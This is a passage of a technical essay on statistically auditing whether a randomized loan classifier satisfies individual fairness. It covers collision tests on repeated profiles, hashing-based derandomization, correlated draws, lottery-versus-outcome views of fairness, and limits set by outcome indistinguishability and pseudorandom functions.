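Kim and colleagues were mainly concerned with how difficult it is to obtain the metric. They assumed that a learning program gets only a random sample of pairs, with a noisy judgement of the distance for each, perhaps from a panel of experts. The program then can't guarantee fairness for every pair, but it can for every set in the collection, provided no set is too rare in the sample. The number of judgements it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles the judgements needed.

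The protection depends on which sets the collection contains. Kim and colleagues give an example with two large populations, one with better credit on average. The average distance between them is large, so comparing only the two populations as wholes allows a lender to favour everyone in the first over everyone in the second, even those in the second who are qualified. A collection that also contains the pairs of qualified people from both populations would forbid this. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using all the sets that some simple kind of rule, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

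If a set contains mostly similar people, the average gap limits how many pairs can have large gaps. Suppose the average distance and τ are both 0.01. The average gap is then at most 0.02, so no more than a tenth of the pairs can have a gap above 0.2. Kim and colleagues state the general result that if the average distance is at most ε, then for any p, at least a share 1 − p of the pairs have gaps no more than (ε + τ)/p above their distances. The guarantee is loose, and in this example it leaves out up to a tenth of the pairs, which may all involve the same few people.

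A program with access to its own probabilities can check the inequality directly. An auditor with one decision per person can't, because the inequality takes the absolute value of each pair's gap before averaging. In a set of similar pairs, the average gap is 0 if everyone has a chance of 1/2 and about 0.5 under the table of coin flips, but the auditor can't use single decisions to distinguish these policies. The auditor can estimate only the signed average of π(x) − π(x'), in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. The signed average can't exceed the average gap, so if the signed average is too large, the lender also fails metric multifairness. Comparing the two branches is a test of this kind for the set of all north-south pairs. A condition called multi-accuracy is also based on checking signed averages in many groups at once. Adding more sets lets the auditor catch more kinds of unfair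 treatment, but no number of sets chosen in advance would reliably detect the table.

### Two decisions on the same profile

Repeated profiles can expose a violation of individual fairness. Suppose that over several years the lender decides on n = 100,000 applicants with scores from 648 to 653. The other fields on its form allow M = 1,000,000 equally likely profiles in this range. The lender uses the milder kind of table, filled at random with probabilities of 1/2 + e or 1/2 − e, with e = 0.1.

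Two applicants who share a profile also share its probability. If the lender draws their decisions independently, it approves both with probability (1/2 + e)² and refuses both with probability (1/2 − e)², or the other way round. The probability that the decisions agree is therefore

(1/2 + e)² + (1/2 − e)² = 1/2 + 2e²,

which gives the 0.52 mentioned earlier for e = 0.1, compared with 0.50 if everyone had a chance of 1/2.

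The auditor can expect about N = n²/(2M) pairs of applicants with the same profile, or 5,000 in this example. The table should produce 2,600 agreements on average, compared with 2,500 if everyone had a chance of 1/2. If everyone did, the number of agreements would have a standard deviation of √N/2, or about 35, so the extra 100 agreements are about 2.8 standard deviations.

For other values, the expected signal in standard errors is

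2e²N / (√N/2) = 4e²√N = 2√2 × e²n/√M.

The auditor therefore needs on the order of √M/e² applicants. When n is exactly √M/e², the signal is 2√2, or about 2.8, as in the example. The number of repeated pairs is then 1/(2e⁴), regardless of the number of profiles.

| Possible probabilities | Gap between unlike profiles | Applicants for a signal of 2.8, with one million profiles | Repeated pairs among them |
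|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 8 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.1 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.02 | 10 million | 50 million |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of applicants needed. Quadrupling the number of profiles only doubles it, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants.

With 100,000 applicants, about 905,000 of the million profiles never appear in the records. Another 90,000 appear only once, so the auditor has no second decision to compare. All the evidence about agreement comes from the about 4,700 profiles that appear at least twice.

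The auditor can't obtain more repeats by rounding the data, such as by treating incomes of 40,000 and 40,001 as the same. If rounding reduced the million profiles to 10,000, there would be 500,000 apparent repeats, but only the original 5,000 would share a row of the table. The expected excess would still be 100 agreements, but the standard deviation would rise to about 354, so the excess would be less than 0.3 standard deviations. For the same reason, the auditor's records must include every field that the classifier uses.

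A lender that reuses its old decision whenever it receives an identical application would also raise the agreement rate, even if every first decision came from a fair coin toss. As with the comparison of branches, the auditor has to assume that the draws are independent.

### Whether a better test exists

A better test could reduce the number of applicants needed, but not by much. Lee and Barber's limit on distinguishing such a table from a fair coin was D ≤ 2ne²/√M, where D is the total variation distance between the data sets, n is the number of applicants and M is the number of profiles. The false-alarm and miss rates can sum to 0.1 or less only if D is at least 0.9. When e is 0.1 and there are a million profiles, that requires at least 45,000 applicants. Counting agreements achieves the same error rates with about 116,000.

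The problem is closely related to uniformity testing, in which one must decide from a sample whether all the items in a collection are equally likely. A natural method counts how often two draws produce the same item, which happens least often when all items are equally likely. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that this method needs a sample of order √M/ε² for M items, where ε is the distance from uniformity it must detect. No method can do better, up to a constant factor. The earlier analysis of the method had guaranteed success only with a sample of order √M/ε⁴, which is 100 times larger for ε = 0.1.

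The lender's records fit this problem if each combination of a profile and a decision is one item. If every applicant has a 1/2 chance of approval, all two million items are equally likely. If some applicants have a chance of 1/2 + e and the rest have 1/2 − e, the distribution of items is at total variation distance e from uniform. A coincidence is a repeated profile with the same decision both times. The agreement rate is still the better statistic for an auditor, because dividing by the number of repeated pairs removes the effect of some profiles being more common than others.

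### Lee and Barber's confidence intervals

The required sample of √M/e² also explains how precisely an auditor can estimate an applicant's probability without assumptions about the policy. Setting n equal to √M/e² and solving for e gives

e = M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

If a table varied much less than this, the variation would be practically undetectable in the records. A distribution-free interval has to allow for such tables, so it can't be much narrower than e. Lee and Barber proved that the expected length is at least of this order, up to a maximum that doesn't depend on n. In their bound, M counts only the profiles that cover most of the population. With 100,000 applicants, M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) is about 0.03 for ten thousand profiles, 0.1 for a million, and 1 for ten billion, which is n². Short intervals therefore require far fewer than n² profiles.

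Lee and Barber also constructed an interval that achieves this rate. The auditor first guesses the policy, for example by fitting a logistic model to half of the records, and then uses the other half to measure how far off the guess is. For each profile that appears at least twice in that second half, the auditor takes the average decision, subtracts the guess and squares the result. Even a perfect guess would differ from the average of a few random decisions, so the auditor then subtracts the sample variance of the decisions divided by their number, which estimates the squared error due to chance. Lee and Barber's statistic is the sum of these differences, with more weight given to profiles with more decisions.

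With a guess of 1/2 and two decisions on a profile, the profile's contribution depends only on whether the decisions agree. If the lender approved both applicants, the average is 1, the squared difference from the guess is 1/4 and the sample variance is 0, so the profile contributes 1/4. Two refusals also contribute 1/4. If the decisions differ, the squared difference is 0 and the sample variance is 1/2, and subtracting half the variance gives −1/4. The statistic is therefore the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, all divided by four. In the example with 2,600 agreements and 2,400 disagreements, it is 50, or 0.01 per repeated pair, which is e².

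Because chance determines which profiles repeat, the squared error of the guess on the repeated profiles indicates its average squared error on all profiles, including those that never appear. Lee and Barber use this to put the same margin around the guess for every applicant. The resulting 90% interval is valid whatever the distribution of the data, even if most new applicants have profiles the auditor has never seen.

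The result is more informative about how the length changes with n and M than about what an auditor could achieve in practice. For a million profiles and 100,000 applicants, Lee and Barber's 90% interval would run from 0 to 1 because the formula has large constants. The constants in their lower bound are small, so in the same example the bound rules out only expected lengths below about 0.003. Lee and Barber leave a practical version to future work.

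### Variation that fairness allows

A high agreement rate shows that approval probabilities vary between profiles, which isn't necessarily unfair. The fair lender described earlier has an approval probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 600 to 1 at 700. If applicants' scores are evenly spread over that range, two people with the same profile get the same decision two thirds of the time. This lender has no violations, yet its agreement rate is far higher than the 52% in the example.

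In general, if the probabilities have mean μ and variance v over the repeated pairs, the decisions agree with probability

μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2v.

The auditor can estimate μ from the approval rate among those pairs and work out v. The auditor can refute fairness only if v is larger than individual fairness allows. If all the profiles are within D of each other, a fair lender's probabilities lie in a range no wider than D, and their variance is at most D²/4. For scores from 648 to 653, this variance adds at most 0.00125 to the agreement rate. The variance in the table of 0.4s and 0.6s adds 0.02, so allowing for fair variation reduces its signal only slightly, from 2.8 to about 2.7 standard errors.

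If the auditor found 2,600 agreements and an approval rate of 50%, the estimate of v would be 0.01, with a 95% lower limit of about 0.0042. A variance of 0.0042 requires a range of at least 0.13, so some pair of profiles in the records would have a violation of at least 0.08.

### Naming the pair

The auditor would still not know which applicants the lender had treated unfairly. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied the same difficulty for a large collection of coins with unknown biases. If someone tosses every coin twice and the four possible sequences of heads and tails each come up about a quarter of the time, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. With t tosses per coin and enough coins, Tian and colleagues could recover the list of biases with an average error of order 1/t, but could not tell which coin had which bias. They mention that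 medical researchers could learn how widely the risk of a disease varies between genotypes, even with too few patients of each genotype to tell which ones carry a high risk.

They also explain that accuracy is limited because tossing each coin t times gives information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's probability of heads. One decision per profile therefore gives the auditor only the mean approval probability, and a second adds the variance. Very different policies can share both. Under one policy, half of the profiles might have a probability of 0.4 and half 0.6. Under another, 96% might have a probability of 0.5, while the lender always approves 2% and always refuses the other 2%. Both policies have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, but the largest gap between profiles' probabilities is 0.2 under the first and 1 under the second. Because both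 are symmetric around 0.5, even three decisions per profile would not distinguish them. The auditor would need four, and among 100,000 applicants only about four of the million profiles would appear that often.

Suppose the lender approved all four applicants with one of these profiles and refused all four with another. Even if the auditor knew that every profile's approval probability was either 0.4 or 0.6, the chance that the first profile had 0.6 and the second 0.4 would be only about 70%. The auditor would also have picked out these two profiles because they looked suspicious, and they might not be especially similar.

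An unremarkable agreement rate doesn't prove fairness either. If exactly half of the 5,000 repeated pairs agreed and the approval rate was 50%, the 95% upper limit on v would be about 0.0058. v would be below that limit even if the lender always approved 10,000 of the million profiles, always refused another 10,000 and tossed a fair coin for the rest.

An auditor can feasibly name a pair that violates individual fairness when applicants share a small number of profiles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use the simplest method, averaging the decisions on each profile separately. With K profiles and n applicants, the expected length of the resulting interval is at most of order √(K/n). Suppose the form allows only 100 profiles and each appears 1,000 times among 100,000 applicants. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.064 that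 holds for all 100 approval probabilities at once with 95% confidence. The auditor can name any pair whose observed approval rates differ by more than the distance between the profiles plus 0.13. If no two observed rates differ by more than the distance between their profiles, the auditor can certify that no pair has a violation above 0.13.

This method is impractical for a million profiles. A margin of 0.1 for a single profile takes about 184 decisions, so an auditor who wanted that margin for every profile would need at least 184 million applicants. That is over 1,800 times as many as it takes to detect that the probabilities vary. Barber proved that no number of applicants is enough if a feature varies continuously and profiles never repeat.

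## A classifier whose coin flips are fixed in advance or shared

The imaginary lender with a table of coin flips resembles a method that engineers have proposed for practical use. Many engineers would rather not deploy a randomized classifier, so they replace it with a deterministic one that behaves similarly overall. This is called derandomization. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) analyses a method that comes close to replacing the lender who tosses a fresh coin for every applicant with the lender who uses the table.

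Randomized classifiers often come from training methods that must satisfy several constraints at once, such as similar error rates for different groups. Cotter and colleagues point out that these classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that anyone who can resubmit a case can keep trying until they get a better decision. If a spam filter stops each message with 99% probability, a spammer could send hundreds of copies and expect a few to get through.

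The standard way to remove the randomness is to approve everyone whose probability is above 1/2, but this can greatly change the overall results. If everyone has a 51% chance of a loan, the new rule approves everyone, whereas the old one refused about 49%.

### A separate threshold for each profile

The method that Cotter and colleagues analysed uses a hash function, a formula that turns its input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. The lender picks one hash function at random, and this choice is the seed. For each applicant, the program hashes the profile to a whole number from 1 to k, divides it by k to get a threshold, and approves the applicant if π(x) is at least the threshold. (Cotter and colleagues also shift the thresholds by half a step, which makes little difference.)

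Suppose k is 1,000 and an applicant has π(x) = 0.62. If the profile hashes to 417, the threshold is 0.417 and the lender will approve this applicant every time. A nearly identical profile with the same probability might hash to 903, and the lender would then refuse that applicant every time. If π(x) = 1/2 for everyone, the classifier is in effect a fixed table that lists one coin flip for each profile.

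The hash functions come from a pairwise independent family, which means that for any two different profiles, every pair of numbers is equally likely. The decisions for two applicants with different profiles are therefore as unrelated as if the lender had tossed a separate coin for each, though this guarantee covers only two profiles at a time. Cotter and colleagues proved that if applicants are spread evenly over C profiles and k is large, the error in overall rates, such as the approval rate, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√C.

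Cotter and colleagues tried this on six data sets. In one task, a classifier predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, and they added up the share of passing students it identified at each of four settings. On new data, the cutoff at 1/2 changed this sum by 0.099, while hashing changed it by 0.001.

No deterministic method works well if many applicants share a profile. If 40% of applicants have the same profile, and the randomized classifier approves each of them with probability 1/2, it would approve about half of them, while a deterministic classifier must approve all of them or none.

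Hashing gives the same person the same answer every time, but it often gives similar people different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, made this precise. They constructed a set of extremely similar profiles, as many as one likes, and a policy that gives half of them a probability slightly above 1/2 and the rest slightly below. The gap equals the smallest distance ε between any two of the profiles, so the policy has no violation. They proved that after hashing, every pair of profiles gets opposite decisions with probability at least

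1/2 − ε − 1/(2k).

This is close to the 1/2 that a table of coin flips would give, and Wu and colleagues call the result almost maximally unfair. However, they judge the original policy by the gap between two people's chances of approval, and the hashed policy by how often the two would get opposite decisions across all the hash functions the lender might pick. If the original lender tossed a fresh coin for each applicant, similar applicants would also get opposite decisions about half the time. Under the hashed policy, each applicant's chance of approval is still within 1/k of π(x) until the lender picks a hash function, which fixes every profile's chance at 0 or 1.

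### One threshold for everyone

Wu and colleagues also considered a simpler method. The lender draws one number r between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose π(x) is at least r. Each applicant's chance of approval before the draw is exactly π(x). Two applicants get opposite decisions only if r falls between their probabilities, which happens with probability |π(x) − π(x')|. No method with the same approval chances can give them opposite decisions less often.

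For the lender with the sloping policy, this amounts to drawing a single cutoff score between 600 and 700. Applicants with 650 and 651 points get opposite decisions in only one draw out of a hundred.

The disadvantage is that everyone's result depends on one number. If everyone's probability is 1/2, the lender approves either all applicants or none. With the sloping policy and evenly spread scores, the overall approval rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

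A computer has to pick r from a finite list, and Wu and colleagues proved that this makes some unfairness by their measure unavoidable. Suppose profiles vary continuously and a lender picks at random from N deterministic classifiers, at least one of which approves some people and refuses others. Then there are people with arbitrarily similar profiles who get opposite decisions with probability at least 1/N. This is a small problem in practice, because the minimum is 0.001 with 1,000 possible thresholds and about one in four billion with 2³², the number Cotter and colleagues used in their experiments.

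As a compromise, Wu and colleagues let similar people share a threshold without giving everyone the same one. Cotter and colleagues had already suggested sorting similar profiles into fixed groups before hashing, but a fixed boundary always separates the same neighbours. Wu and colleagues instead form the groups at random with locality-sensitive hashing, which puts any two people in different groups with probability equal to the distance between them. Each group then gets its own random threshold. For example, a lender using credit scores could pick a random dividing line between 600 and 700, then draw one threshold for everyone below the line and another for everyone above.

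If two applicants at distance d have probabilities p and q, with p no larger than q, they get opposite decisions with probability

q − p + 2p(1 − q)d,

plus or minus at most 2/k. The term 2p(1 − q)d is the cost of sometimes putting them in different groups, and it is never more than d/2. If the original policy satisfies individual fairness, the total is therefore at most 1.5d + 2/k.

The table compares the three methods for the lender with the sloping policy, assuming evenly spread scores, 10,000 equally common profiles and a large k. With all three, applicants with 650 and 651 points have chances of 0.50 and 0.51 before the draw.

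| Method | Probability that 650 and 651 get opposite decisions | Standard deviation of the overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each profile | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| A threshold on each side of a random line | 0.015 | 0.26 |
| One threshold for everyone | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The compromise makes the approval rate only slightly more stable here, because the random outcomes of just two groups don't average out much. It stabilizes the rate more when most applicants are far apart, because the hash then spreads them over many groups.

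Wu and colleagues also give a guarantee for the particular classifier the lender ends up with. They state that if the original policy is fair and k = 500, then with probability at least 3/4 the classifier treats both members alike in at least 76% of all pairs within a distance of 0.05. Their proof has a gap because it requires the standard deviation of the share of pairs treated differently to be no larger than its mean, but they prove this only for the variance. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives 68% instead.

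### Draws that depend on each other

The individual fairness inequality depends on π(x) and π(x'), each person's own chance of approval, but not on how the lender links the draws. If two applicants each have a chance of 1/2, the lender could toss one coin for both, so they always get the same decision. It could toss a separate coin for each, so their decisions differ half the time. It could also toss one coin and approve one applicant on heads and the other on tails, so their decisions always differ. All three methods satisfy the inequality because the two applicants' chances are equal.

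An employer with a single job to fill has to link the candidates' draws. The general task, which Dwork and Ilvento call the cohort selection problem, is to choose exactly k of n candidates so that everyone's chance of selection satisfies the fairness inequality. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) mentions a simple solution, which is to draw the k candidates completely at random, giving each a chance of k/n. If two equally good candidates apply for one job, each then has a chance of 1/2, but they always get opposite decisions.

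Suppose an auditor collects 500 such appointments, in each of which the employer tossed a fair coin to choose between two equally good candidates. Every candidate had a chance of 1/2, so there were no violations. But exactly one candidate in each pair got the job, so an auditor who assumed the draws were independent would have to conclude that in practically every pair one candidate had a chance near 1 and the other near 0, which is close to the largest possible violation.

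A limit on the number of places matters much less when there are many places. If a lender gives 2,000 loans to a random half of 4,000 applicants, the standard error of the difference between two equal-sized branches is almost exactly what it would be with independent draws.

Sharing one coin across a whole group is much worse for the auditor. Suppose the lender's northern and southern branches each serve 2,000 similar applicants, and the lender tosses one coin to decide which branch approves everyone and which refuses everyone. Each applicant has a 1/2 chance of approval, so the policy is fair, but one branch's approval rate is always 100% and the other's is 0%. In the earlier comparison of the branches, individual fairness allowed a difference of 0.05. If a fair policy used independent draws, the difference in approval rates would exceed that limit by 0.95 with probability less than one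 in 10⁷⁰⁰. With the shared coin, it does so every time, in one direction or the other.

Even weak correlations between decisions can make the test unreliable. In the earlier example, the gap between approval rates of 62% and 48% exceeded what individual fairness allowed by 5.8 standard errors. If the decisions for any two applicants at the same branch had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error would be about 4.6 times as large, because the small correlations add up over almost two million pairs of applicants at each branch. The excess would then be only about 1.3 standard errors.

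Hashing each profile separately does not increase the standard error, because pairwise independence rules out such correlations. But the auditor could no longer use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires all the draws to be mutually independent. A weaker inequality that uses only the variance would limit the probability of an excess this large to about 3%, instead of less than one in ten million.

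If the auditor knows nothing about the links, no set of decisions can refute individual fairness. For any list of decisions, however suspicious, the lender could have prepared that list and a second one with every decision reversed, then tossed one coin to choose between them. Everyone then had a 1/2 chance of approval, so the lender was fair, yet the auditor had a 1/2 chance of seeing that list. Any test that flags the list would wrongly flag this fair lender at least half the time.

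The auditor is better off if the lender draws a new, independent seed each day. The lender's excuse then holds only if a separate coin landed the right way every day, and the probability of that over five days is 1/32, or about 3%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs decisions from at least five independent draws, however many applicants each draw covers. Five draws can be enough. If applicants at both branches have the same scores, the auditor could decide in advance to raise the alarm whenever the north branch approves everyone and the south branch no one on five days in a row. A fair lender would set off that alarm at most 1/32 of the time.

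Linked draws can also hide unfairness that arises later. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that picks a team and later promotes its highest performer. The company could give similar candidates the same chance of joining a team but almost always put minority candidates on teams with a more qualified majority candidate, which would make them much less likely to be promoted. An auditor who checked selection and promotion separately could find each fair, because the company compares people for promotion only with their own teammates. To detect the unfairness, the auditor would have to compare candidates' chances of being both selected and promoted.

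### The lottery or the classifier in use

Suppose the lender with the sloping policy draws one threshold on opening day, gets 0.5, and keeps it for years, which fixes the cutoff at a score of 650. There is no violation if "the policy" means the lottery over thresholds, but if it means the classifier in use, applicants with 649 and 650 points are again treated differently enough to give a violation of size 0.99.

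The lender with the table of coin flips could make the same defence, because every profile had an even chance when the lender tossed the coins. To call that lender unfair is to judge it by the finished table, but some philosophers and economists would judge it by the lottery that produced the table.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 for the value of giving people a "fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* gives the example: a coin toss decides which of two people gets a good, or the same person gets it however the coin lands. One person goes without in either case, but both have a chance only if the toss decides. Aziz and colleagues, in *Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Fairness in Resource Allocation*, note that when two people want one indivisible good, every deterministic allocation leaves somebody envious, which is a reason to randomize. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine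 Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this reasoning to algorithms, drawing on the philosopher John Broome to argue that people with a claim to a scarce resource should get a chance of it, even if they end up with nothing.

However, Broome does not think a lottery makes things perfectly fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. The lottery is a substitute when equal outcomes are not possible. This defence suits an employer with one job better than a lender who could afford to approve applicants with both 649 and 650 points.

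The bioethicist Nir Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that fairness does not apply directly to how prospects and risks are distributed, and that making them equal has no value in itself. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, also defends a focus on outcomes against Diamond's criticism, though he looks for ways to take account of fair chances within that approach. An extreme case from Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, shows why somebody might distrust chances. One person is picked at random and given everything. Everyone has the same chance, but the result can be extremely unequal whoever wins.

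Machine learning researchers have made a similar complaint about methods that equalize error rates between groups by randomizing the decisions for part of the better-off group. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object that the people affected aren't necessarily the uncertain cases but "simply the ones who were unlucky".

In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2021) argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to justify a result to the people who lose, and that it must also be true that "the result could easily have gone the other way". A lender who tosses a coin when an application arrives can tell a rejected applicant this. It is less clear that a lender can say it to someone whose profile lost a draw years earlier and who would lose again on every new application.

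Decisions made with a single seed are one draw from the lottery, however many applicants they cover. An auditor who cares about chances before the draw therefore needs to know which seeds were possible, how likely each was, and whether the lender tried several and kept the one it preferred. Suppose a lender using hashed thresholds wants to refuse ten particular people, each with a chance of 1/2. It would need to try about 1,000 seeds on average to find one that refuses all ten, which takes a computer almost no time. The decisions would look like those from an honest draw unless the auditor knew which ten people to check. The lender could rule this out by committing to the seed publicly before seeing any applications.

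An auditor who cares about the classifier in use has an easier job. If that classifier is deterministic, opposite decisions for two similar applicants prove a large violation without any statistics. The auditor only has to establish that the classifier is deterministic, for example by reading the code or submitting the same profiles again. Someone who judges outcomes alone, as Eyal does, would not need to check even that, because one applicant got the loan and the other did not.

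This standard is very strict, though. If applicants form a chain in which each is similar to the next, every deterministic lender who approves some of them and refuses others violates it. Someone who holds this view would probably want a looser rule, such as a limit on the share of similar pairs that get opposite decisions. With scores evenly spread from 600 to 700, a fixed cutoff at 650 gives opposite decisions to about 3% of the pairs that are within five points of each other, while hashing the sloping policy does so for about a third. An auditor can estimate that share from ordinary records, with one decision per person, and certify that it is below a stated limit.

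## An auditor with limited computing power

The limits so far apply to every possible test, including tests that no computer could finish. A real auditor can only use tests that run in a reasonable time, so a lender can hide violations that someone with unlimited computing power could detect from the decisions. Dwork, Kim and colleagues worked out what such limited tests can detect in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They studied the accuracy of predictions rather than individual fairness, so only part of their theory applies here.

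### A medical board and its files

In the paper's example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years after a treatment. The board receives patients' files, each with a five-year outcome that is either real or simulated from the program's prediction. In a simulation, a patient with a predicted chance of 0.7 survives with probability 0.7. If the board can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones, it can't use the files to show that the predictions are wrong.

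A test A reads a file and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of answering 1 when the outcomes are real and its chance when they are simulated. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a given collection of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test in the collection has

|Pr[A(x, o) = 1] − Pr[A(x, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where x is the profile of a randomly chosen patient, o is the real outcome and õ is the simulated one.

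Suppose half of the patients are under 60, and 80% of them survive, compared with 40% of the older patients. The program gives every patient a 0.6 chance of survival. A test that answers 1 for every survivor has no advantage, because 60% of patients survive in both the real and the simulated files. A test that answers 1 only for survivors under 60 answers 1 for 40% of the real files and 30% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.1.

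If the collection contains every conceivable test, a program can pass only if its predictions are close to the patients' true chances of survival on average, but if it contains only efficient tests, a program can pass while being wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues imagine that half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but that no efficient computation can determine from a patient's file which half the patient belongs to. A program that gives every patient a 0.5 chance of survival then passes all the efficient tests, although each patient's true chance is either 0 or 1.

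The definition has four versions, depending on what the board may learn about the program. With "no access", the board has only the files. With "sample access", each file also shows the program's prediction for that patient. With "oracle access", the board can ask for a prediction for anyone, such as an imaginary patient who has the same tumour as a real patient but is ten years older. With "code access", the board gets the program itself.

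### Tests of single records measure averages

Suppose the board has no access to the predictions, so a test sees only a profile and an outcome. For any given profile, the answer can depend only on whether the patient survived. Let S₁ be the set of profiles for which the test answers 1 if the patient survived, and S₀ the set for which it answers 1 if the patient died. A profile can be in both sets or in neither. The probability that the test answers 1 is

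Pr[x is in S₁ and the patient survived] + Pr[x is in S₀ and the patient died].

Real and simulated files contain the same mix of profiles, so this sum can differ between them only if the survival rate in S₁ or S₀ differs. The simulated survival rate in a set is the program's average prediction for that set. The test's advantage is therefore at most the error in the average prediction for S₁ plus the error in the average prediction for S₀.

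A program is multi-accurate for a collection of sets if its average prediction for each set is within α of the true average. If α is ε/2 and the collection includes S₁ and S₀ for every test, the program satisfies the no-access version of outcome indistinguishability. Conversely, the board can check the program's accuracy on any set S with a test that answers 1 if the patient is in S and survived. The test's advantage is the error on S multiplied by the share of patients in S. An error of 0.1 in a set with 1% of the patients gives an advantage of 0.001, so ε must be very small to protect small groups.

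When each file also shows the program's prediction, a test can treat patients differently according to that prediction. The corresponding condition is multi-calibration. For each set S in the collection and each prediction v that isn't very rare in S, the patients in S with prediction v must have a true survival rate within α of v. Dwork and colleagues proved that multi-calibration and the sample-access condition imply each other, with some loss in the tolerances. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that if a test uses the prediction and the outcome but not the profile, the resulting condition is closely tied to ordinary calibration.

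A program can be multi-accurate without being multi-calibrated. If every patient's true chance of survival is 1/2, a program could assign each profile a prediction of 0 or 1 at random. It would be multi-accurate for any collection of reasonably simple sets, because its predictions would average about 1/2 in each set. But it would badly fail multi-calibration, because only half of the patients it gave a 100% chance of survival would survive.

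### From patients to loan applicants

In an audit of a lender, the lender's decisions take the place of nature's outcomes, and the lender's policy π takes the place of the patients' true chances. The auditor's hypothesis, a fair policy h such as "everyone has a chance of 1/2", takes the place of the program. The auditor simulates decisions from h and looks for a test that distinguishes them from the lender's records. One practical way to find such a test is to train it, as in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), which trains a distinguisher on some of the data to check whether a classifier's probabilities fit real outcomes.

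The argument about averages still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the outcomes come from. An auditor who tests records one at a time can measure only approval rates in sets of profiles. If h has the right average in every set that the auditor's tests can pick out, none of those tests can reject it. This is why comparing groups never detected the table of coin flips.

A test that looks at many records at once can do better, but its advantage is also limited. If we replace the lender's decisions with simulated ones, one record at a time, the test's total advantage on n records is at most the sum of its advantages at the n steps. For the table of coin flips with M equally likely profiles, adding up the chance of a repeated profile at each step gives the earlier bound of n(n−1)/(2M).

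Dwork and colleagues proved that for any nature and any collection of tests, some program passes the tests, and its size doesn't depend on how complicated nature is. *Defensive Generation* (2026) adds an efficient procedure for finding such programs, including for outcomes with more than two values. In a fairness audit, this means that there is always a policy the tests can't distinguish from the lender's records, but that policy need not be fair. If one branch approves 62% of its applicants and another approves 48% of very similar ones, any policy that fits both rates must also treat the two groups differently. To refute individual fairness, the auditor has to rule out every fair policy, not just one such as "everyone has a chance of 1/2".

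The levels of access don't carry over directly either. They describe access to the program that makes the predictions, which in this audit is the auditor's own hypothesis, h. The auditor can already read and query h freely, and learns nothing about π by doing so. The levels would matter if the lender disclosed its probabilities and the auditor checked the decisions against them.

An auditor may be able to submit the same application to a lender twice and see whether the decision changes, whereas a medical board can't repeat a treatment on the same patient to see whether the outcome changes. A different argument, from cryptography, shows how a lender could hide a table of coin flips even from an auditor who repeats applications.

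### A table computed from a secret key

A real table of coin flips would need a row for every possible profile, which could mean billions of rows. A lender can get almost the same effect from a short program that uses a pseudorandom function. This is a family of functions f_K, one for each key K, and anyone who knows K can compute f_K(x) quickly. If the lender picks K at random, no efficient program without access to K can distinguish f_K from a truly random function with more than a negligible advantage, even if it can query the function at any inputs, one after another. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/(key length) as the key gets longer.

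The first lender picks a secret key K on opening day and approves an applicant with profile x if f_K(x) = 1. The second lender has no key. It tosses a fair coin the first time it sees a profile, records the result as its decision, and repeats that decision whenever the same profile arrives again.

The lender with the key settled every decision on opening day, so about half of all close pairs have a gap of 1, as with the table. Under the notebook lender, any two people who are the first to apply with their profiles each have a chance of 1/2, however similar or different they are. There is no violation between them. (Someone who judges the lottery over keys, instead of the classifier in use, would have no reason to prefer either lender.)

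Suppose an efficient auditor could tell these lenders apart, for example by accusing the lender with the key 60% of the time and the lender with the notebook 50% of the time. The auditor may choose each profile based on earlier answers and may submit the same profile repeatedly. We could then use this auditor to break the pseudorandom function, as follows.

We receive a box that contains either f_K, for an unknown random key, or a truly random function. We run the auditor's procedure, put each profile the auditor submits into the box, and return the answer as the lender's decision. The auditor then sees exactly what the lender with the key would show if the box contains f_K, and exactly what the lender with the notebook would show if it contains a random function. The second case holds because tossing the coin for a profile when it first comes up gives answers with the same distribution as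 tossing it in advance. We guess that the box contains f_K if the auditor makes an accusation.

This guess is "f_K" 60% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, an advantage of 0.1, and making it takes hardly any longer than the audit. A pseudorandom function rules out such a large advantage for so fast a test, so no such auditor can exist. The same argument applies to anything the auditor might calculate from the answers. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) states the data processing inequality, which is that processing two data sets can't make them easier to distinguish, and states that a version of it also holds when only efficient tests are allowed.

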